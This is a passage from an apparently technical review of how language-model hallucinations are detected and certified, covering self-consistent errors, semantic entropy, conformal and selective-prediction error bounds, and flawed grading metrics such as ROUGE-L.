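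Many of the same questions led to high-certainty errors with both introductions, which suggests that these errors aren't just noise. When Simhi and colleagues judged certainty by probability, 18% to 36% of the questions that led to a high-certainty error with at least one introduction did so with both. For random selections of wrong answers, the overlap was only 3% to 13%.

But the 10–40% range probably includes some grading mistakes. Simhi and colleagues list six example errors, and at least two look correct. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, but the answer key had "biodiversity". Another answered that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the 2018 remake, but the key had June Lockhart, from the original series.

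Drawing more samples with the same introduction would miss many of these errors. Asking the question again without the introduction should catch most of them, because the model had answered correctly without it six times out of six.

### False claims that follow other false claims

In a long answer, the model builds on what it has already written. If a biography wrongly places a chemist in Vienna, the model may name a supervisor there in the next sentence.

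Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied such chains in long answers by Qwen3 models. Claude extracted the claims in each answer and checked them using web search. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, 50% of claims right after a false one were also false, compared with 29% after a true one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. These figures include only answers with both true and false claims, so that topics the model knew nothing about wouldn't dominate.

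Semantic entropy was lower on the later false claims in a chain than on the first one, so a detector would be less likely to flag them.

| Qwen3 model | First false claim (nats) | False claims that follow it (nats) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 33% |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

The later claims were also almost four times as numerous, with 10,900 compared with 2,858 first claims.

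Chakrabarti's method of computing the entropy may explain part of the drop. An entailment model compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and labelled each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral. The score is the entropy of these labels. If none of the answers mentions the claim, they are all labelled neutral and the entropy is 0. A detail that builds on an earlier fabrication is unlikely to appear in other answers, so the low entropy may partly reflect omission instead of agreement. A score that counts omissions against a claim, like the one that did well in Bouchard and colleagues' tests, might catch more of these errors.

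Chakrabarti's own explanation depends on a stronger model as a reference. For each token x that the first model could write next, the disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = log p(x, first model) − log p(x, reference model)

The average squared disagreement, weighted by the first model's probabilities, has two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the square of the average disagreement. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls "risk", measures how much the disagreement depends on which token the first model picks. Suppose the first model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The values of δ are −0.59 and 1.61, so the average is 0.51 and the variance is 1.21.

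At the start of the first false claim, both the first model's entropy and its disagreement with the reference model rose sharply. The entropy fell halfway back within one token, while the spread of the disagreement (the square root of its variance) took three to five tokens. A score based only on the first model can't measure this spread, because the spread depends on the reference model's probabilities.

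Chakrabarti then used the reference model to reduce the variance during writing while keeping the average disagreement the same. This lowered the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% in six models. The result supports the explanation, but the method isn't a practical fix because it requires running a stronger model alongside the first, and anyone who has a stronger model could have it write the answer instead. Chakrabarti describes the reduction as an upper limit on what a practical version could achieve.

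The reference model can also be wrong. If both models share a misconception, they may assign similar probabilities to the false answer, which would put δ close to 0. Shared misconceptions are more likely when both models come from the same family, as in most of these tests, although the timing result also held with DeepSeek-V3 as the reference.

Larger models are less reliable, as the paper's title suggests, only in that their share of false claims rises more, in relative terms, over the course of an answer. On one set of prompts, this increase was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% for the largest. But the largest model started with a lower share of false claims, 11% compared with 63%. It was also more accurate overall, with evidence supporting 75% of its claims, compared with 37% for the smallest.

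### When low entropy decides which answers to show

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies how low-entropy errors affect a system that abstains when it is uncertain. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have zero entropy and six of those are wrong. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the system must show all 60 or none. Unless the higher-entropy answers are more accurate, at least 10% of any answers it shows will be wrong.

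Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had an entropy of 0, so entropy couldn't separate them. The AUROC, the usual measure, was still 0.84 and gave little sign of the problem. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system declined to answer nearly all of them. When the researchers tuned the threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target. These errors also limit what a certificate based on entropy can guarantee.

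Adding a probe trained to predict correctness improved results in most cases, because it could separate answers with the same entropy. It did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the hardest medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe was harder to calibrate. All the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Ding tested a larger model on harder questions and found a higher error rate among its consistent answers. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and took 50 samples per question. With GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The two models were about equally accurate overall, so GPT-4.1's greater consistency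 was misleading.

Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in every test, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the models' preference for options in certain positions, which wouldn't affect open-ended questions. The data came from students' coursework, which didn't record the exact model versions, but a smaller re-run with known versions gave a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its error rate among high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

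### Why models repeat wrong answers

Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but did not test either. If many web pages repeat a myth, a model that imitates them will give the myth a high probability and repeat it in most samples.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, provide indirect evidence for the first cause. They measured how often reformatting the prompt changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, three older models changed 18–23% of their answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they changed 50–56%. The models' accuracy on the two sets was similarly low, so wrong answers were much more stable where misconceptions were common.

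Misleading patterns in the data can have a similar effect even when no page states the false answer. For example, a model may learn that people with a certain surname usually have a certain nationality, then give the wrong nationality for someone who is an exception. In controlled experiments, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that such patterns often produced highly confident errors. Larger models still made these errors, and so did models fine-tuned to refuse questions they couldn't answer.

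Training that rewards guessing is another possible cause. It explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why the model repeats the same wrong answer. In an example from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for a person's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. A consistency check would easily catch these guesses. A model repeats a wrong guess only if something else makes it favour that answer.

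Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, may cause consistency checks to miss wrong answers by making the model's answers less varied. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each question in TruthfulQA and grouped them by shared word pairs. For 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group. Sampling scores can't rank these questions, but token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60 on them, slightly better than chance.

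To find the cause, Liu compared models before and after this training. All the samples fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and for 28.5% with the version trained to follow instructions. In another model, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers and to 4% after preference training. The effect varies greatly, and such training need not cause repetition. The share was only 1% for an instruction-tuned Mistral model and 0.5% for Tulu 3, which had also had preference training.

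Step-by-step reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off, using the same weights. For each problem, Althoubi computed the probability that two random wrong answers match:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give wrong answer a. If six wrong samples split 4, 1 and 1 among three answers, then C = 12/30, or 0.4. If all six agree, C is 1.

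Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. But reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user would see fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones would be harder to detect with a consistency check.

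### Why varying errors are still worth catching

Many wrong answers vary from sample to sample, and catching them is useful even if consistent ones get through. Semantic entropy detected these varying errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across Tan and colleagues' tests, well above its usual results when both kinds of error are mixed.

When Kim and colleagues told models to reply only with an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, which at least one variant of the prompt corrects, and 36% were confabulations, which persist in every variant. Ordinary sampling can catch less than 62% of the errors, because some semantic illusions repeat until the wording changes, as in the 3691 example.

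Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" reduced the 36% to 4%. Most of these errors were reclassified as expressed uncertainty. This is encouraging, but an error was reclassified if even one reply among all the variants was uncertain, so a user who asks once may still get a confident wrong answer. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the persistent errors that remained.

Ganesh and colleagues also point out that varying errors confuse users and reduce their trust, while repeated errors spread misinformation. Their example is a question about treating a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options changed order. The instruction-tuned version consistently chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked the first model twice might notice a problem, but asking the second model again would make its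 answer seem more reliable.

Catching repeated errors usually requires information from outside the model, such as documents or a different model's judgement. Of the methods Kim and colleagues re-tested, only those that added outside knowledge corrected a noticeable share of the persistent errors, about 20%. A consistency check can still reduce the number of wrong answers, and it costs much less than having an expert check each answer.

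How much a consistency check helps depends on the mix of errors. Suppose that, per 100 questions, a model makes 20 errors that vary between samples and 10 that repeat, and a check catches 80% of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones. The number of wrong answers falls from 30 to 14. If a better model makes 5 varying errors and the same 10 repeated ones, the check reduces the number from 15 to 11.

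## What would a certified limit on wrong answers say?

A certificate is a claim about questions that nobody has asked yet. For a system that answers some questions and abstains on others, it has this form:

With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the error rate among answered questions is at most ε.

The calibration set is the collection of questions with checked answers that the developer uses to set the abstention threshold. The developer chooses ε, the limit on the error rate, and δ, the accepted risk of drawing a calibration set so misleading that the limit fails. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, aim for a limit of this form for language models. In symbols, it is

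P_Z{ P(wrong | answered) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − δ

where Z is the calibration set.

### What counts as wrong, and for which questions

The limit depends on the rule for judging answers. Lee and colleagues count an answer as right if it entails the reference answer, and people label the examples. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932", then "It opened in 1932 and Gustave Eiffel designed it" counts as right, so the certificate would not cover the false claim about Eiffel.

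In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) judge short trivia answers by the share of the reference answer's words they contain. An answer that names two candidates could pass this test if one of them is right.

The calibration questions must also represent the questions users will ask. Lee and colleagues assume the questions are independent draws from the same source. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' basic result needs only exchangeability, which means reordering the questions does not change their joint probability. Suppose a library collects 2,000 questions, shuffles them, and has its staff check the answers to the first 500. Those 500 are exchangeable with the other 1,500, because every order was equally likely. They may not be exchangeable with next year's questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting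 certified limits without this assumption.

A certificate can hold even if the model is inaccurate and the suspicion score is poor. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that such guarantees hold for any score, but that a poor score makes the result useless. Here, a poor score would force the system to abstain on most or all questions.

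### The two layers of probability

The inner probability, P(wrong | answered), is the long-run share of wrong answers among those the system shows for future questions, once the developer has fixed the threshold. The outer probability is over the developer's random draw of the calibration set, which may be unusually easy.

Suppose 100 companies use the same model and each draws its own calibration set from the same source. With ε and δ both at 5%, about 95 or more of them should have an error rate of at most 5%. The rest drew misleading calibration sets, and the certificate doesn't limit how high their error rates are. A company can't tell from its own calibration set whether that set is misleading.

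A company with a true error rate of exactly 5% has about a 13% chance of seeing eight or more wrong answers among 100 shown. This wouldn't violate the certificate, which limits the long-run rate.

### Three promises that are easy to confuse

Papers on hallucination use the word "guarantee" for at least three different promises. One is the limit on the error rate among answered questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this rate the selective risk and write it as a ratio:

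error rate among answered = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered)

Another guarantee limits only the numerator of this fraction, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call this share the hallucination risk and prove limits on it. An abstention counts as zero error, so the system can meet the limit by answering fewer questions, even if the answers it does give are often wrong.

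Suppose a system is certified to answer at most 5% of all questions wrongly, and it abstains on 80%. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 200 and may get 50 of them wrong, so up to 25% of its answers could be wrong. In general, a limit of α on wrong answers as a share of all questions allows an error rate among answered questions of up to α divided by the fraction of questions answered. A limit on the error rate among answered questions is stronger, because it also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also distinguishes the two quantities.

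The weaker limit is still useful to a company that pays compensation for each wrong answer, since it may care most about how many wrong answers it gives per 1,000 questions. The person reading an answer, however, needs the stronger limit.

The last promise is about a set of answers. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) keeps sampling answers until a calibrated rule stops it, and guarantees that the set probably contains at least one acceptable answer. If the question is when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, a set containing 1930, 1931 and 1932 would satisfy this promise, although two of the three answers are wrong. The user still has to pick one, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice. A set of draft reports could help a radiologist who can compare them with the scan, but a set is less useful to someone who can't recognise the right answer.

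### How much abstention a limit requires

A strict limit can force a system to abstain often, even if its score ranks the answers perfectly. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of questions on which it must abstain:

minimum abstention = (μ − ε) / (1 − ε)

where μ is the model's error rate when it answers everything and is higher than ε. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and the limit is 5%, the minimum is 0.25/0.95, or about 26%. The best possible system shows all 70 right answers and between three and four wrong ones per 100 questions on average.

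Kotte's five smaller open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, were wrong on average on 44% of TriviaQA questions and 80% of Natural Questions. To meet a 10% limit on wrong answers, they would have to abstain on at least 38% and 78% of questions, respectively. Answers counted as correct only if they exactly matched the reference, so some marked wrong were probably right but worded differently. Stricter grading like this increases the abstention needed to meet the limit.

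### Calculating a limit from checked answers

Suppose a developer has already set a threshold, and experts check 300 of the answers that pass it and find that all 300 are right. The true error rate is probably low, but it may not be zero.

If the true rate is b, the chance that one answer is right is 1 − b, and the chance that all n answers are right is (1 − b)^n. A high value of b would make 300 right answers in a row very unlikely. The upper bound is the value of b at which this chance falls to δ:

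(1 − b)^n = δ, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With n = 300 and δ = 0.05, b is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than 5% of samples of 300 answers would contain no errors. The developer can therefore state a limit of 1% with 95% confidence. When b is small, 3/n approximates it well at this confidence level.

When the experts find k errors, the same reasoning uses the chance of finding k or fewer:

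Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n answers are wrong. The table gives the solution b at 95% confidence.

| Checked answers | None wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6.3% |

The bound is always higher than the observed rate, and the gap shrinks slowly as the sample grows. To certify a 5% limit, a developer needs at least 59 checked answers, and with only 59, none can be wrong. With 300 checked answers, up to eight can be wrong, which is an observed rate of 2.7%.

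Only answers that the system would show count towards n. If it answers 40% of questions, the developer needs about 750 calibration questions to get 300 shown answers.

With no errors in 300 answers, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% raises the bound only from 1.0% to 2.3%. The choice of formula can matter more. Hoeffding's inequality, a common and simpler alternative to the binomial bound used here, gives 7.1% for the same answers at 95% confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the binomial bound is the tightest possible in this setting.

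The calculation assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at these answers. A developer who tries ten thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors may have picked one that did well by chance. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds and no errors in 300 answers, this raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.8%. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this correction, but their search halves the range at each step, so with 5,000 labelled examples it tries only 13 thresholds.

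### Limits that hold only on average

Some certificates have no outer layer. They limit the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn.

Suppose nine out of ten calibration sets lead to a threshold with an error rate of 4%, and the tenth leads to one with 14%. If the system answers the same number of questions at every threshold, the average error rate is 5%, so an average limit of 5% holds. But a developer who drew the tenth set has a system that is wrong 14% of the time. A high-probability limit of 5% with δ = 0.05 would not hold, because 10% of calibration sets lead to a higher error rate.

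When sets of answers are meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, the true rate depends on which calibration examples are used. Angelopoulos and Bates show that it is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 examples. By the same formula, the typical range is roughly 84% to 95% with 100 examples.

An average limit is easier to meet. For the share of all questions answered wrongly, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues choose the least strict threshold that satisfies

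(wrong answers shown in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 5%, this allows 49 wrong answers. The binomial bound at 95% confidence allows only 38.

An average limit implies a high-probability limit, but a very weak one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that, with an average limit of α, the chance that the true rate reaches α/δ is at most δ. An average limit of 5% therefore guarantees, with 90% confidence, only that the rate is below 50%. They also give methods with much better high-probability limits. A developer who calibrates once and then uses the threshold for a year needs a high-probability limit, because they have only one calibration set and cannot average over others.

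Even an average limit is hard to prove for the error rate among answered questions. As a system answers more questions, the share of all questions it answers wrongly never falls, but the error rate among its answers can rise or fall, because the added answers may be more or less accurate than the earlier ones. With a 5% target, 19 right answers offset one wrong answer, so a lucky run of right answers can make a less strict threshold look safe.

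Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact case in which a published method's true error rate exceeds its target. That method chooses the least strict threshold that meets a condition on the calibration data. They propose a method that leaves a margin for instability in this choice, and they prove a limit on its error rate that holds on average.

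Their paper also shows why a reader should check what δ refers to. One of its results holds with probability 1 − δ, but that probability concerns separate labelled data from an earlier stage. The limit is still an average over the final calibration sets, so it doesn't guarantee the error rate of the particular threshold a developer uses.

### Where these guarantees come from

Guarantees about sets of answers come from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed between 1996 and 1999. Suppose a user has 99 calibration examples and scores each by how badly its right answer fits the model's predictions. If a new example is exchangeable with them and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. If the user keeps every candidate answer that scores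 no higher than the 95th lowest calibration score, the resulting set contains the right answer with 95% probability.

This probability is an average over calibration sets. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that the usual version of the method also has a guarantee that holds with high probability, with a slightly looser limit. The result follows from older work on tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a given share of a population with a given confidence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces tolerance regions to papers by the statistician Samuel Wilks from 1941 and 1942.

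Limits on the error rate among answered questions come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Researchers had worked on it for about 60 years when Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks. They took an already trained image classifier, used its highest output probability as the confidence score, and chose a threshold with the binomial bound.

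On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, they certified with 99.9% confidence that the error rate was at most 1%. The classifier still answered 79% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, they certified a limit of 2%, and the classifier answered almost 60% of the images. They counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the classifier's top five, so this limit, too, depends on how an error is defined.

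Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of categories, so checking an answer is easy. Lee and colleagues extended the approach to free text by judging answers with entailment. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a more recent method that, with high probability, limits the error rate among answered questions.

### What a limit leaves open about a single answer

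A limit of 5% applies to the overall error rate, not to the chance that each answer is wrong. Suppose a system shows 1,000 answers, of which 900 are to easy questions and 100 to hard ones. If 1% of the easy answers and 41% of the hard ones are wrong, the system makes 50 errors, an overall rate of 5%. Someone who asks only hard questions gets a wrong answer 41% of the time. Vovk makes the same point with a method that errs for 10% of men and no women, and suggests that both groups could object to calling its error probability 5%.

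The certificate also doesn't identify which 50 answers are wrong. A self-consistent error can have the lowest possible entropy, so the system shows it along with its most reliable answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such guarantee for language models as an average over examples, "not certainty for each answer".

More calibration data would not fix this. Vovk proved that a method which guarantees coverage for each individual case must usually produce sets too large to be useful, unless exactly the same case is likely to recur. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) likewise concludes that no meaningful method can give such a guarantee without assumptions about the data. These proofs are about sets of answers, but a system that abstains has a similar problem, because checked answers to other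 questions can't rule out that the model is wrong about a new one.

A developer could certify a separate limit for each group of questions, such as medical or legal questions. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating each group separately, which requires checked answers for every group. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a 5% limit holds in all of ten groups can divide δ by ten, which raises the minimum from 59 error-free answers to 104 per group, or 1,040 in total.

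## Why do the heuristics not supply such a limit?

Consistency checks are popular partly because they do not require checked answers, but a certificate does. Lee and colleagues note that heuristics of this kind "do not provide certified control" over hallucinations. Comparing samples better would not change this, because the scores depend only on the model, while the error rate also depends on which answers are true.

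### What ten matching samples show

Ten matching samples support a limit only on how much the model's answers vary. If we apply the binomial bound to matching answers instead of correct ones, ten matches out of ten show with 95% confidence that the model gives this answer at least 74% of the time. Twenty matches raise the figure to 86% and a hundred raise it to 97%, but the answer may still be false.

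Extra samples only make the estimate of the model's behaviour more precise. If a model gives a wrong year 60% of the time and the right year 40% of the time, the majority answer of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

Even when samples disagree, the right answer may not be among them. OpenAI's paper on why models hallucinate gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word has only one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

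Internal states have a similar limitation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that these states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and reveal errors reliably only when errors and facts come from different internal processes. For example, a model asked where someone studied might name the city where they worked. It recalls this wrong answer in much the same way as a right one, so existing detectors struggle to separate the two.

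### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose a model with fixed weights answers a set of questions, and a check of any kind accepts or rejects each answer using only the model's outputs or internal states. The samples and scores are identical in a possible world where every accepted answer is true and in one where every accepted answer is false, so the check accepts the same answers in both. Its error rate among answered questions is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

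Suppose a limit B is calculated from the scores alone. To be a certificate, B must be at least as high as the error rate with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever world is real. In the second world the error rate is 1, so B must be 1 with at least that probability. But the calculation uses the same data in both worlds, so B is just as likely to be 1 in the first. The only limit that the scores can certify is therefore 100%, which is useless. The exception is a system that never answers, since it shows no wrong answers in any world.

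A small version of this happens whenever a fact changes. A model trained before an election names the old prime minister in every sample. When the new one takes office, the samples and scores stay the same, but the answer becomes false.

The argument also works with worlds less extreme than the second one, which can fairly be called absurd. Models learn from text about the real world, and people would have written different text if all the models' stable answers were false. But if a world in which 20% of the accepted answers are false fits everything we know, then no limit below 20% is justified. To exclude that world, we would have to assume something about how closely agreement among the model's answers follows the truth.

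Lee and colleagues describe one assumption that would be enough, which is that the score is perfectly calibrated:

P(right | score = t) = t

If a score is calibrated, meaning that a share s of the answers scoring s are right, then a system that shows only answers scoring at least τ has an error rate of at most 1 − τ. A threshold of 0.95 would guarantee a 5% limit. But calibration depends on how often answers are right, so testing it requires answers that have been checked. When the score is the share of samples that agree, self-consistent errors violate calibration, because they score 1 and are all wrong.

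*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result, that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only text cannot verify that a model is honest, even when it is. The paper suggests that systems could avoid this problem by also reporting structured information about their internal state. This information might show whether a model's stated confidence matches its actual uncertainty, but it would not certify that an answer is true, because the internal state is the same in both worlds.

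### The error rate before the check matters

Someone might accept all this and point to a detector's test results. Suppose tests on labelled data show that a check rejects 80% of wrong answers and only 20% of right ones. This still doesn't determine how many of the accepted answers are wrong. If a share π of all answers is wrong before the check, then

error rate among accepted = 0.2π / (0.2π + 0.8(1 − π))

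| Wrong before the check | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 62% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |

The check divides the odds of a wrong answer by four, whatever those odds were. It can bring the error rate down to 5% only if at most about 17% of the answers were wrong to begin with. If a developer moves the same check from easy questions to hard ones, the error rate after the check could rise from 2.7% to 27% even though the detector is just as good.

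Without labels, the acceptance rate isn't enough to work out π, the share of answers that are wrong, because the share of wrong answers a check rejects can vary. Suppose a check accepts 62% of answers and rejects 20% of right ones. If it rejects 80% of wrong answers, as it did in a particular test, then 30% of all answers were wrong, as were 9.7% of the accepted ones. But the check rejects a smaller share of wrong answers when more of the errors are self-consistent. If it rejects only 50% of them, then 60% of all answers were wrong, as were 48% of the accepted ones.

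*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows how much the starting error rate can affect how well a fixed threshold works. Its detector uses the internal states of a second model to check whether retrieved documents support an answer. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 overall but 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers. Much of this drop could follow arithmetically from the lower error rate, since the check in the table would have an F1 of 0.83 when 60% of answers are wrong and 0.44 when 10% are. The paper advises users to set their own threshold if their model's hallucination rate differs from the test data's.

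The detector's ability to rank answers can also change with the questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested detectors on Scientist QA, a set of questions that models can get wrong even when they can answer questions about each relevant fact separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than chance, compared with an average of 0.79 in the *Nature* study. SelfCheckGPT had 0.58. A method given the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, but the comparison is not like-for-like because the profiles contain the relevant facts.

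### Why reported scores can mislead

Published scores may also be inaccurate for the questions researchers tested. One cause is using the test data to choose a method or threshold. Suppose ten methods each have a true error rate of 10%, and each accepts a separate set of 100 answers. There is about a 45% chance that at least one of them makes five or fewer errors. Someone who reports only the best result could then claim an error rate of 5% or less for a method whose true rate is 10%.

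If the entailment model groups samples badly, the score ranks answers less well, and labelled data would reveal this. But if the model also grades the answers, its mistakes make the labels wrong. Suppose a system shows 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If the model marks 40 of the wrong answers as right and 10 right answers as wrong, the measured error rate would be 7% instead of 10%. A limit calculated from these labels could then be too low.

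Many researchers have graded answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which is cheap but unreliable. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the generated answer, recall is its length divided by that of the reference, and the final score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

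If the reference is "1932", the answer "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/7, so its F1 is 0.25. With the common threshold of 0.3, the grader marks this correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "It opened in 1932", the answer "It opened in 1931" scores 0.75, and the grader marks it as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this kind of grading with the judgement of three annotators, using 200 of a Mistral model's answers to questions from Google searches. ROUGE-L found 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but 60% of the answers it marked wrong were right. GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference by meaning, found just as many wrong answers, and 26% of those it marked wrong were right. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both would probably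 do better on ordinary answers.

They then re-tested several detectors with both graders. The table gives the average AUROC on three sets of questions. Perplexity is based on the average log probability of the answer's tokens, and the last two methods use the model's internal states.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
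| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Effective rank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Semantic entropy ranks first of the four on both models with the better grader, but third on one model and second on the other with ROUGE-L. The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on the Google questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the new value, but relative to the original value the drop is 31%.

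Answer length explains much of the distortion. Wrong answers tended to be longer, as did correct answers that ROUGE-L mistakenly marked wrong, so a detector that mostly responds to length looks better than it is. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content, which raised the measured AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 on one set of questions.

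*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) explains why this kind of grading error is worse than a random one. Random errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. For example, if right and wrong answers are equally common and the grader mislabels a random 10% of each, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. But errors that correlate with a detector's scores can raise or lower that detector's AUROC relative to the others, and a larger test set doesn't remove this bias.

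Santilli and colleagues confirmed that the ranking of detection methods changed with the grader, using eight methods, seven graders, four models and four datasets. Grading by meaning with a language model agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers. The best threshold for word overlap varied between tasks, so no single value was reliable.

The two papers differ on how well answer length detects hallucinations. Santilli and colleagues found that it ranked last once a language model did the grading. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of several samples still had an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral when the prompt included examples. Semantic entropy did better on both, with 0.77 and 0.73.

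A language model is a better grader than word overlap, but it also makes mistakes. Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing its grades with human judgements before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same model for detection and grading, since the detector and grader may then share errors. Without a reference answer, a language model grader is another heuristic, and the two-worlds argument applies to it too.

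### Learning from true statements only

A detector could also learn from examples instead of relying on agreement. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether true examples alone would be enough. They model the problem as a game:

1. There is a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. An adversary secretly picks one as the real world.
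2. The adversary also picks the set of statements that the language model can produce.
3. The detector sees true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears sooner or later. It may ask whether a statement is true in any of the listed worlds and whether the model can produce it.
4. After each statement, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false one.

The detector succeeds if its guesses are eventually right and stay right. It doesn't have to know when it has reached this point.

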